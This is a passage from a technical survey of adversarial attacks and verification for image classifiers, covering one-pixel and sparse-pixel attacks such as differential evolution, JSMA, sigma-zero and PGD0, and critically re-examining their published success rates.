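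Some methods of testing networks look for inputs that activate units which earlier tests left inactive. These methods don't search for attacks that leave the activation pattern unchanged, because such attacks activate no new units. Gopinath and colleagues also attacked the image of the 3 with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to change many pixels at once. It had to alter almost every pixel on the stroke and changed the activation pattern considerably, whereas DeepCheck needed to alter only one pixel and left the pattern unchanged.

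Ten training images and one network with 30 hidden units are not enough to estimate how common critical pixels are. The network was also inaccurate by MNIST standards, and its mistakes suggest that many images lie close to a boundary between labels. The experiment is better evidence of how rankings and attacks relate within one network than of how vulnerable classifiers are in general.

### Searching other paths

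*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which appeared at about the same time as DeepCheck, also combines ordinary runs with symbolic analysis, but it aims to cover more of the network's possible behaviour and finds adversarial images in the process. Two of DeepCheck's creators later worked on *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021), a tool that translates a trained network into Java so that an existing symbolic execution program can analyse it.

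PyCT, a tool for testing Python programs, uses the solver to find an image that takes a different path through the network, whereas DeepCheck looks for one that takes the same path but gets a different label. PyCT then runs the network on the new image to see whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, PyCT collects the branches on the new path and tries another. Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) extended PyCT to convolutional and recurrent networks in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*. They used DeepSHAP, a method for approximating Shapley values, to choose which pixels to treat as unknowns.

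Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, extended PyCT to transformers. A transformer calculates exponentials, which their solver can't handle as formulas, so they replace each one with its current numerical value. This makes the solver's answer approximate, so they count an attack as successful only after checking it on the original network.

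The tests covered 100 CIFAR-10 images on each of five networks: three small transformers, ResNet18 and VGG16. The attack could change a single input number, chosen using SHAP, and had 15 minutes per image. It changed the network's label in 300 of the 500 cases, compared with 75 for differential evolution, a black-box search that repeatedly recombines its best attempts. A change of label counted as a success even if the original label was wrong, so these figures don't show how often the attacks caused new errors.

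When Hong and colleagues gave the SHAP-chosen pixel random values instead of the solver's, the label changed in only 1% to 5% of tests, so choosing an important pixel was not enough. This suggests the solver was finding values that random choice usually misses. A stronger comparison would have tried all 256 levels of the chosen number, which takes seconds and would have found every attack that changes only that number.

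They also used SHAP to decide which branches to try first. On the two-layer transformer, this raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 out of 100, compared with trying branches in the order they appeared. It also cut the median time from 468 seconds to 230, not counting the time to calculate the SHAP scores. As in DeepCheck, using importance scores mostly made the search faster.

The number of paths remains a problem for all these methods. Rangaya, Sng and Trinh (2024), in *Effective Search Space Pruning for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, reduce it by looking for small groups of conditions that contradict each other. Any path that contains such a group is impossible, so the search can skip it. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that concolic testing still focuses on whether individual units are active, which captures relatively little of how a network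 behaves.

### Proofs that cover every pattern

Verifiers can now provide the guarantee that DeepCheck could not. The main difficulty is the number of pixel sets. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), an MNIST image has 16 billion sets of four pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. An earlier verifier, Calzone, reduced the work by checking larger sets that together contain all the smaller ones. For instance, if no change to a certain 20 pixels can flip the label, then no change to any five of them can either. Calzone still often failed to finish within five hours for five-pixel changes.

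*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) handles many sets of pixels at once. It first computes a linear lower bound on the margin that holds whichever branches the ReLU units take. For each pixel, it then computes the most that any allowed change could lower this bound. This amount is close to the quantity in the flip condition, since it includes the rival's logit, the sign of the coefficient and how far the pixel can change. For a budget of k pixels, the program subtracts the k largest amounts from the bound. If the result is still positive, no k-pixel attack can succeed.

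If the result isn't positive, the program splits the problem into smaller cases, for example by requiring that a particular pixel be among those changed. Each smaller case has tighter limits. The program sends any case it can't settle this way to a solver that accounts for every activation pattern.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, mostly on MNIST, and left out images they already knew could be attacked within the pixel limit. Their program proved 99.8% of the remaining cases safe against changes to three pixels and 86.6% safe against changes to five. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 units, it proved that 91 of 100 images keep their label under any change to three pixels, taking about 5 seconds per image. All ten of DeepCheck's images could be flipped by changing one pixel, so its results are a poor guide to larger networks, even on the same dataset.

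## How often does changing one pixel flip a prediction, and why?

In the best-known experiments, changing one pixel flipped the predicted label for 16% to 72% of images. The experiments used four convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2014. Much of the variation comes from the choice of images rather than the networks.

### Changing random pixels

In 2016, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested how common critical pixels are by changing random ones. They drew 1,000 test images from each of four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL10 (96×96-pixel photographs of objects). They used two convolutional designs, Network-in-Network and VGG, and counted only images the network classified correctly. For each image, they made half as many random picks as the image had pixels, changed each chosen pixel separately, and checked the network's label.

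Before an image enters these networks, software shifts and rescales its values so that they lie on both sides of zero, usually within a few units. The test keeps the sign of each channel value in the chosen pixel and sets its size to p, which was 1, 5, 10 or 100. Even p = 1 sometimes changed the prediction, for example from automobile to truck or from cat to dog, and the change to the image was often hard to see. With p = 100, almost 80% of the tested pixels in CIFAR-10 images were critical on average.

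The 80% figure does not apply to real images, because a value of 100 is far brighter than white, or far darker than black, and no ordinary image file can hold it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that some of their changes fall outside the valid range. The result shows that nothing in these networks limits how much influence one pixel can have, but not how many pixels could flip the label if changed to an allowed colour.

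Critical pixels were less common in MNIST and STL10 than in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that most MNIST pixels are background and so matter little, and that each pixel matters less in STL10 because its images have nine times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. For ImageNet, they changed random sets of 50 pixels instead of single pixels, trying up to 5,000 sets per image. Larger changes again made more of the sets critical.

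### A greedy search with valid colours

Their second attack keeps every value within the valid range and chooses pixels more carefully. It needs the classifier's probability for the true class, not just the predicted label.

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Change each one separately by a large amount, which may be out of range, and record the probability of the true class. These changes are only a test.
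3. Take the five pixels that lowered the probability most, and multiply their values by 1.5. If a result goes past one end of the valid range, wrap it round to the other end, so that a very bright value becomes a dark one.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat the test on the pixels in small squares around those five, for up to 150 rounds. A pixel that has just changed sits out the next 30 rounds.

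The table shows some of the results. The last two columns are averages over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Network | Error before attack | Error after attack | Pixels changed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network-in-Network | 0.33% | 91.42% | 2.24% | 18 |
| SVHN | Network-in-Network | 9.71% | 97.06% | 4.51% | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network-in-Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% | 38 |
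| STL10 | Network-in-Network | 29.81% | 58.17% | 1.20% | 111 |
| ImageNet | VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 0.43% | 216 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 0.55% | 276 |

The error rate after the attack includes images that the network already got wrong, which matters most for ImageNet. VGG CNN-S classified only about 42% of the images correctly before the attack, and the attack flipped roughly 85% of those. For the more accurate VGG-19, it flipped about 48% of the correctly classified images. The pixel counts are also upper limits, because the search never checks whether it could restore some changed pixels and still keep the wrong label.

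Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also trained variants of the CIFAR-10 network with different filter sizes, numbers of layers or learning rates. These variants misclassified 25% to 43% of the altered images.

They then compared the changed pixels with the saliency map, which ranks pixels by the size of their gradient. On ImageNet, the top 10% of the map contained a little over 23% of the pixels that the search had changed. Random selection would give about 10%, and with around 200 changed pixels per image, the difference is much too large to be chance. The search therefore found some high-gradient pixels without computing a gradient, but most of the pixels it changed were outside the top 10%. Similarly, the top 5% of DeepCheck's ranking by gradient size contained only 14% of the critical pixels.

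### The one-pixel attack

Trying every one-pixel change to a colour image is impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion altered images. Su and colleagues search these images with differential evolution, a general method that improves a collection of candidate solutions by combining them.

Each candidate for a one-pixel attack is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column, its row, and its new red, green and blue values. A candidate for a three-pixel attack has 15 numbers, five for each pixel.

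1. Create 400 candidates. Their positions are spread evenly over the image, and their colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the range.
2. Apply each candidate to the image and run the network. To push the image towards a particular wrong class, score the candidate by that class's probability. To cause any error at all, score it by how far the true class's probability falls.
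3. For each candidate, pick three others at random, r₁, r₂ and r₃, and create a "child": r₁ + 0.5 × (r₂ − r₃).
4. Compare each child with the one candidate it would replace, its "parent", and keep whichever scores better.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations.

Suppose r₁ is (10, 20, 200, 50, 0), r₂ is (16, 12, 100, 250, 40) and r₃ is (12, 18, 60, 90, 20). Half the difference between r₂ and r₃ is (2, −3, 20, 80, 10), so the child is (12, 17, 220, 130, 10). The child changes a pixel near the one r₁ changes, and gives it a greener colour. Early in the search the candidates are far apart, so the steps are large. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences between them shrink, and so do the steps. Each child is compared only with its own parent, so one good candidate can't immediately displace all the others.

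Standard differential evolution also has a step called recombination, or crossover, in which the child takes some of its numbers from its parent (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*). Su and colleagues leave this step out.

The search could stop early, but the stopping rule varied between experiments. In the first CIFAR-10 experiment, it stopped once the chosen wrong class had a probability above 90%. In a later one, it stopped as soon as that class overtook the original class. On ImageNet, it stopped when the true class fell below 5%. An attack could succeed without reaching the 90% or 5% threshold, as long as a wrong class ended up ahead.

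The search tries at most about 40,000 of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no one-pixel change would flip the prediction, and the success rates are lower limits for the images tested.

### What the success rates count

Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel could move 67.97% of CIFAR-10 images and 16.04% of ImageNet images to at least one other class. The network's average confidence in the wrong class was 74.03% on CIFAR-10 and 22.91% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the first three rows of the table.

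| Network | Images | Flipped by one pixel | Average confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 68.71% | 79.40% |
| Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 71.66% | 75.02% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 63.53% | 67.67% |
| All Convolutional | CIFAR-10, original test set | 22.60% | 56.57% |
| Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, original test set | 35.20% | 60.08% |
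| VGG16 | CIFAR-10, original test set | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The headline CIFAR-10 figure comes from a version of the dataset on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. According to Su and colleagues, its 300,000 test images include some that have been rotated, clipped, blurred or damaged with a few random bad pixels. The 500 images sampled per network also included some that the network already misclassified. On correctly classified images from the original test set, the average success rate was about 30%.

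The two experiments differed in several ways. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as flipped if any of them worked. This makes little difference, since on the original test set the nine searches and a single search for any error gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other.

The misclassified images can't explain most of the drop either. The three networks had accuracies of 83% to 87%, so about 15% of the Kaggle sample was probably misclassified. Even if all of those images counted as successes, the success rate among the rest would still be around 62%. Su and colleagues suggest that the cleaner images are harder to attack because the networks classify them more accurately and confidently. They had also retrained the networks and slightly changed the design of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate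 the effect of image quality.

So 30% is a better figure than 68% for how often changing one pixel causes a new error on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, at least for these networks and this search.

The ImageNet result is less precise because it comes from only 105 images, about 17 of which changed label. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%. The network, AlexNet, had an accuracy of 57.3%, and Su and colleagues don't say whether they excluded images it already misclassified. They also gave the search the same number of attempts as on CIFAR-10, although a 227 × 227 image has 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded more often. The confidence was low partly because the search was scored only on lowering the true class's probability. With 1,000 classes, another class can then rank first with a low probability.

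The reported figures changed considerably between versions of the paper. The first version, from October 2017, reported a success rate of 73.8% with 98.7% average confidence. A 2018 revision reported success rates of 68.36% for CIFAR-10 and 41.22% for ImageNet, with average confidences of 73.22% and 5.52%. The final version reported almost the same rate for CIFAR-10 but only 16.04% for ImageNet, so older articles may quote an ImageNet rate more than twice as high.

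### More pixels, and random attempts

Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate for the All Convolutional network on the Kaggle images from 68.71% to 86.53%. The success rate for changing the prediction to one particular wrong class rose from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels, the two rates were 86.34% and 44.00%.

On the same network and images, a perfect search would never do worse with five pixels than with three, because an attacker with five can do everything that an attacker with three can. The small fall from 86.53% with three pixels to 86.34% with five may be because the search has more difficulty with 25 numbers than with 15. It may also come from a change of network, because the five-pixel test is described in the paper's text as using the All Convolutional network but is listed in the results table under Network-in-Network.

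Some label changes are much easier to cause than others. Changing one pixel often made the classifier label a cat as a dog, but rarely as an automobile. Changes that were common in one direction were mostly common in the other too. There were exceptions. On the original test set, for example, one pixel often changed the label from ship to airplane but seldom from airplane to ship. In a rare case, changing one pixel in a photograph of a dog could produce any of the other nine labels, depending on the pixel and its new colour.

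Su and colleagues also tried random pixels with random colours, which flipped 49.70% of the Kaggle images on the All Convolutional network, 41.72% on Network-in-Network and 15.57% on VGG16. They give the number of attempts as 100 per image in one description and as 80,000 evaluations, the same as for differential evolution, in another. If 100 random attempts can flip half the images, many images must have a large number of critical pixels, whereas with 80,000 attempts a few per image would be enough. The 80,000 figure doesn't match their settings for differential evolution, which allow only about 40,000 evaluations.

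### Attacks that need fewer queries

Differential evolution needed an average of 12,400 to 20,000 runs of the network per image on CIFAR-10, and 25,600 on ImageNet. An attacker who has to send each altered image to an online service may be limited to a few thousand runs. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) reduces the number of runs by preparing a search program in advance.

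The tool OPPSLA starts with a sketch, which is a search program with some of its conditions left blank. The conditions concern the image's pixels and the classifier's output, such as whether the last change lowered the true class's probability by more than a certain amount. OPPSLA fills in the blanks by trying random changes to the conditions on a set of training images and favouring versions that find attacks with fewer queries. The finished program can then attack new images.

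Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested OPPSLA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In its journal version, *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* reports a success rate as good as that of the best earlier attacks, often with a tenth of the queries. Programs that OPPSLA built for one classifier also worked on others, whereas earlier one-pixel attacks start again for every image. An extended version of the tool attacks several pixels and is designed to change as few as possible.

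### Thirty-two studies, few modern networks

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies published between 2017 and February 2026. Most used small images such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four used a wide range of data. The attacks mainly targeted convolutional networks like LeNet, VGG and ResNet. The reviewers rated 28 studies as reproducible, but only two had published their full code.

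Differential evolution was the most common search method, although newer methods are often faster. One of them, RISOPA, was 57 times as fast in its developers' tests. The review reports that OPPSLA reduces queries threefold, whereas its creators claim a tenfold reduction. Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by their published success rates, because the studies used different images, networks, goals and settings.

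The review also covers a study of breast tissue images, in which a one-pixel attack succeeded in 91% of cases where the network had detected a dividing cell, a sign used in grading cancer. Making the network detect a dividing cell in normal tissue was harder.

Morshed and colleagues found almost no standard tests on vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, or on the image networks in models that handle both pictures and text. They say this gap is not evidence that newer networks are safer or more vulnerable.

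The closest result for transformers is from Hong and colleagues, who used concolic testing to flip labels by changing a single colour value. They tested only small transformers.

### Large changes and small margins

Changing one pixel is more likely to flip the label if the pixel can change a lot, if the network is very sensitive to that pixel, or if the margin is small to begin with.

In Su and colleagues' experiments, successful one-pixel attacks changed each colour channel by an average of 123 to 158 levels out of 255, about half of the full range. The gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of changes this large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that can change more pixels, finds that the gradient's linear approximation no longer holds when a pixel is fully changed.

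A large change to one pixel is still a small change to the whole image. A common L∞ limit lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, a total of up to 24,576 levels across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. One pixel can change by at most 765 levels, about a thirtieth as much. An influential explanation of adversarial examples is that many tiny effects add up. Su and colleagues argue that this accumulation may not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive, since changing one pixel was enough to flip the prediction for many of their images.

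Small margins probably account for many of the flips. The success rate was lower on the cleaner CIFAR-10 images, where the networks were more confident, and flips were easiest between similar classes such as cat and dog. This evidence is indirect because Su and colleagues don't compare the margins of the images that flipped with those of the images that didn't.

High-confidence predictions can also be sensitive to a single pixel. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) shows a photograph of a horse in which altering one pixel lowered a ResNet's confidence from 99% to 52%, though the label stayed the same. The margin between the top two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was at least 4.6 before the change and could have been as low as 0.08 afterward.

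### How one pixel's influence spreads

In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters, one pixel affects up to 9 positions in the first layer's output, 25 in the second's and 49 in the third's. Many networks also shrink the grid between layers, so one pixel can affect the whole grid after fewer layers.

Vargas and Su used propagation maps to show how a one-pixel change spreads through a network. They ran a ResNet on a CIFAR-10 image before and after changing one pixel, and subtracted the two sets of outputs at each layer. Each position on the map shows either the largest or the average difference across the layer's filters.

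In a successful attack, the difference between the network's responses to the original and altered images began as a small spot and spread through the layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the grid, and in places it was close to the layer's largest value for the original image. The average difference stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so the strong effects were concentrated in some of the filters.

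But the influence of failed attacks often spread as far as that of successful ones. The failed attack on the horse photograph affected the last layer at least as strongly as the successful attack did. In a photograph of an airplane, the effect spread widely, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. In another failed attack, the effect had almost disappeared by the last layer. Vargas and Su averaged the maps over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks and found little difference between the two groups, except that successful attacks tended to be closer to the centre of the image.

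A one-pixel change can spread through the network's layers without flipping the label. A propagation map shows how much the layers' outputs change, but not whether those changes help another class score higher than the original one.

Convolution isn't necessary for critical pixels either. DeepCheck found them in a fully connected network.

### Moving the attack to a nearby pixel

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each successful attack, they returned to the original image and, without searching again, made the same change to either one of the attacked pixel's eight neighbours or a random pixel anywhere in the image.

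| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows are shares of the successful attacks, not of all 5,000 images. An attack was roughly seven to ten times as likely to still work when moved to a neighbouring pixel as when moved to a random one. Even so, two thirds of the attacks failed when moved by one pixel.

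Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are its receptive fields rather than individual pixels. A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect it, and neighbouring pixels fall in mostly the same receptive fields. They note that the two networks had very similar rates for neighbouring pixels, even though LeNet was much easier to attack.

The design of convolutional layers makes this plausible. The same filter moves across the whole image, so shifting a coloured dot by one pixel mostly shifts its effect by one position, and later layers that combine neighbouring positions make the shift matter even less. However, neighbouring pixels also tend to show the same part of an object, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this similarity from the effect of the network's design. Repeating it on a fully connected network, which has no local receptive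 fields, would help separate the two.

If critical pixels come in clusters, finding one per image misses the others. Zhao and colleagues adapt differential evolution to find many in a single run, by penalising candidates that change pixels close together. They argue that this can reveal weak spots in the background, which explanation methods tend to miss because they focus on the main object. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the weak spots differed between networks.

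### Does a higher resolution help?

One-pixel attacks succeed less often on ImageNet and STL10 than on CIFAR-10. This may be because one pixel is a smaller share of a larger image, but the comparisons differ in more than resolution. Su and colleagues used a different network for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes instead of 10, and searched a smaller share of the possible changes. STL10 also contains different photographs from CIFAR-10.

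In successful attacks, the greedy search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed an average of about 38 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 216 to 276 on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks changed six or seven times as many pixels, in images with 49 times as many. A larger image may therefore offer some protection against an attacker who can change only a fixed number of pixels, but less than its size suggests. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different networks and leave out failed attacks. A better test would use the same photographs at several resolutions and train the same type of network on each.

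### Does dividing the image into patches help?

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and uses one set of weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers. In a 224 × 224 image, a pixel at first affects only one of 196 lists, which it shares with 255 other pixels. This might dilute its influence. But the next step, self-attention, lets every patch affect every other, so a change can reach the whole image in one layer instead of spreading gradually.

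Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, found that patches affect which pixels matter. They summed the gradients over 1,000 photographs, and separately over 1,000 images of random noise. For vision transformers, both totals formed a regular grid in which pixels at the centre of a patch were more sensitive than those at its edges. Deng and Zhou think this happens because every patch passes through the same weights. The pattern concerns small changes and doesn't show whether transformers are more or less sensitive than convolutional networks overall.

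Deng and Zhou also changed the labels that transformers assigned to ImageNet images by altering one pixel, but only after training the transformers on data they had tampered with. This training gave the networks a backdoor, which is a learned response to a hidden signal. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary transformer would respond to a one-pixel change.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that strong gradient-based attacks that can change the whole image reduce the accuracy of vision transformers to nearly zero, as they do for convolutional networks. This gives some reason to doubt that the transformer design itself is protective. But these attacks combine small changes to many patches, so they don't test whether a single patch can dilute a large change to one of its pixels.

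## How do attacks choose which pixels to change?

An attack on several pixels must choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. Many attacks set each channel of a chosen pixel to zero or full brightness, and the sign of the gradient suggests which. Choosing the pixels is much harder than choosing their colours, because there are too many combinations to try and the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient.

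### Too many sets and no slope

The table shows how many sets of one, two and five pixels a CIFAR-10 image contains. The last column gives the number of possible altered images if each changed pixel can take only the eight colours in which every channel is either at zero or at its maximum.

| Pixels changed | Possible sets | Altered images with eight colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 33.5 million |
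| 5 | 9.3 trillion | 304,000 trillion |

A program that tested a million images per second would need almost 10,000 years for the last row. As Cinà and colleagues point out, finding the smallest change that works is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Gradient methods normally avoid trying every option by following a slope, but the number of changed pixels has no slope to follow. A pixel adds 1 to the count as soon as it changes at all, and adds nothing more however much further it changes. Averaging two images that fit a pixel budget can also produce one that doesn't. If one image changes only pixel a and another changes only pixel b, each fits a budget of one pixel, but the image halfway between them has two changed pixels.

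Some attacks try to flip the label by changing at most k pixels, with k fixed in advance, while others look for the fewest pixel changes that will flip it. A single run of a fewest-changes attack gives a success rate for every k, whereas a fixed-k attack needs a separate run for each value.

| Attack | How it chooses pixels | Access needed | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | scores pairs by their gradients | weights | flip the label before reaching a set limit |
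| GreedyPixel | goes down a gradient ranking | output scores and a substitute network | flip the label within a query limit |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | changes everything, then prunes | weights | fewest pixels |
| SparseFool | treats the boundary between labels as flat | weights | fewest changes |
| σ-zero | uses a smooth version of the count | weights | fewest changes |
| PGD0 | keeps the k largest changes after each step | weights | fixed budget |
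| Sparse-PGD | learns a mask and the colours separately | weights | fixed budget |
| CornerSearch | tests every pixel, then combines the best | output scores | fewest pixels |
| Sparse-RS | swaps pixels at random | output scores | fixed budget |
| SA-MOO | evolves images towards several goals at once | output scores | few changes, and small ones |

### Following a gradient ranking

JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, is the 2015 method of Papernot and colleagues that turned saliency maps into a tool for attacks. The Jacobian is the full table of slopes, with one entry for every logit and every input number. The attacker picks a target class t, and JSMA scores pairs of pixels p and q by two sums, which Carlini and Wagner write out:

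α = ∂f_t/∂x_p + ∂f_t/∂x_q

β = the same sum of slopes for all the other classes j, added together

It considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, where brightening both pixels would raise the target class's output and lower the others overall. It changes the pair with the largest −α × β, recalculates the slopes, and repeats until the label is t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

When an attack tests pixels in pairs, one pixel can compensate for the other. Suppose brightening p raises the target logit at a rate of 3 but also raises the sum of the other logits at a rate of 1, so p fails the test by itself. If the corresponding rates for q are 1 and −3, the pair has α = 3 + 1 = 4 and β = 1 − 3 = −2, and it passes with a score of 8.

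On MNIST, JSMA reached the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Each image took less than a second, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the method very slow. Image size probably explains the disagreement, since an MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet photograph form 11.3 billion pairs.

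Another weakness of the formula is that β sums over all the other classes, so a pair of pixels can score well by lowering the logits of classes that had no chance of being predicted, while barely changing the logit of the current label. The margin would avoid this because it compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) adapted JSMA to ImageNet by ranking pixels individually with the gradient of a single loss. With 50 pixels, this version raised a VGG network's error rate to 42.6% when it used the true gradient, and to 49.6% when it used a rough estimate obtained from queries. The estimate surprisingly gave the stronger attack, possibly because its errors spread the changes over more varied pixels.

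*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient only to decide the order in which to test pixels. It computes the gradient of the margin on the unaltered image, adds up the absolute values over each pixel's three channels, and sorts the pixels by this total. The gradient can come from a substitute network, so the attacker doesn't need the target network's weights for this step. The attack then goes down the list, trying eight extreme changes at each pixel. It keeps the best one if it lowers the target network's margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged.

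Since the attack accepts only improvements, a bad ranking wastes queries but can't make the margin worse. Wang and colleagues measured how much the ranking helps on ImageNet, with 20,000 queries per image and each colour value allowed to change by at most 4 levels out of 255. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of images when it took the pixels in random order. A ranking from a substitute network raised this to 60.0%, and a ranking from the target network raised it to 86.1%, so one network's important pixels were only a weak guide to another's.

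By default, the attack keeps the same pixel order throughout, even though each accepted change alters the gradient for the remaining pixels. Wang and colleagues also tried updating the order at intervals and restarting from the top of the list. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit on colour changes, doing this every 100 steps cut the success rate from 100% to 40%, apparently because the attack kept returning to pixels it had already tried.

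Because the attack tests pixels one at a time, it can miss pairs of pixels that lower the margin only when changed together. It also never restores a pixel's original colour, so a change stays in the image even if later changes make it unnecessary. The attack does not limit how many pixels it changes, and it needs more queries for larger images. One pass takes up to 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224 × 224 photograph.

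### Starting with every pixel

Other attacks first find a change that works without limiting the number of pixels, then reduce the number of pixels changed. The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner first looks for the smallest change to the whole image, measured by the sum of the squared pixel changes, that produces a chosen wrong label. It then freezes pixels that contribute little at their original values and searches again using the remaining pixels. It repeats these steps until it can no longer find a change that produces the chosen label.

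The attack measures a pixel's contribution by multiplying its gradient by the amount the pixel has changed. This product is the gradient-times-input attribution score, with the original photograph as the baseline. In the three-pixel example, where s = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 0.1 and the image is (1, 0, 1), the first solution darkens a by 0.36, brightens b by 0.54 and darkens c by 0.09. Pixel c contributes least, so the attack freezes it first. It then freezes a, leaving b as the only critical pixel.

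The contributions are a less reliable guide in a deep network. They are measured on an image in which every pixel has changed a little, and a pixel that helps there may do much less when only a few others change with it. The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it can't undo a poor choice. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe the result as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". The attack is also slow, because each round of pruning repeats a full optimisation. Still, in 2016 it was the first published L0 attack that could make a classifier assign ImageNet photographs to a chosen class.

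SparseFool, from 2019, replaces the pixel count with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. It also treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image. To cross a flat boundary with the smallest L1 change, it changes the input with the steepest slope first and moves to the next steepest only when that input reaches the end of its range. In the three-pixel example, changing b lowers s by 3 per unit, more than changing any other pixel, so SparseFool would change only b, by slightly more than 0.8.

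Real decision boundaries curve, so SparseFool's first attempt often falls short and it must repeat the calculation, which can add more pixels. It also cannot enforce a limit on the number of pixels. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) allowed 20 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. SparseFool left an ordinary ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of 17.5%, while their own attack reduced it to zero.

σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaces the count with a smooth function that stays close to it. If d_i is the change to colour value i, the function is

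count ≈ Σ d_i² / (d_i² + σ)

with σ set to 0.001. An unchanged value adds 0, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996, almost a full unit. A change of 0.02 adds 0.29. The slope is what makes the function useful. At 0.02 it is about 1,300 times as steep as at 0.5, so gradient descent pushes small changes back towards zero and hardly touches large ones.

The attack minimises this count, divided by the number of colour values, plus a penalty that applies only while the network still gives the right label. It therefore alternates between flipping the label and shrinking the change. But the count's slope also falls to zero as a change approaches zero, so small changes shrink without ever disappearing. When Cinà and colleagues used the smooth count alone, the attack altered every value in the image slightly. To fix this, they added a threshold and reset any change below it to zero. The threshold rises while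 the network is wrong, which removes more changes, and falls when the network is right again.

On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, the attack changed a median of 5 colour values, which could lie in as few as 2 pixels. This median makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because images that the network already misclassifies count as needing no changes.

σ-zero has no reason to combine its changes into as few pixels as possible, since it counts colour values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* raises a further problem, which applies to SparseFool too. These attacks make the change smaller instead of concentrating on success at a given budget, so they can stop at 25 pixels for an image that 20 would have flipped.

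### Cutting back after every step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack when every pixel may change by a limited amount. It takes a step along the gradient, cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit, and repeats. PGD0 adapts this method to attacks that may change only k pixels. After each step, it keeps the changes to the k pixels that have changed most and returns all the others to their original colours.

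This adjustment can trap the search. Suppose the budget in the three-pixel example is one pixel, and the attack has already darkened a from 1 to 0.1. The next step darkens a to 0, brightens b by 0.3 and darkens c by 0.05. Pixel a has changed most in total, so the attack resets b and c to their original values. The score is now 0.4, which still gives label A, and changing a can't lower it further. Every later step brightens b by 0.3 and then undoes the change, although brightening b past 0.8 would flip the label. To replace a pixel the attack has already chosen, a new pixel must change more in one step than the chosen pixel has changed over many.

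Zhong and Liu found that testing with PGD0 can overstate a network's robustness. A CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD0 had a robust accuracy of 56.0% when PGD0 attacked it with 20 pixels, but 2.4% against a combination of stronger attacks.

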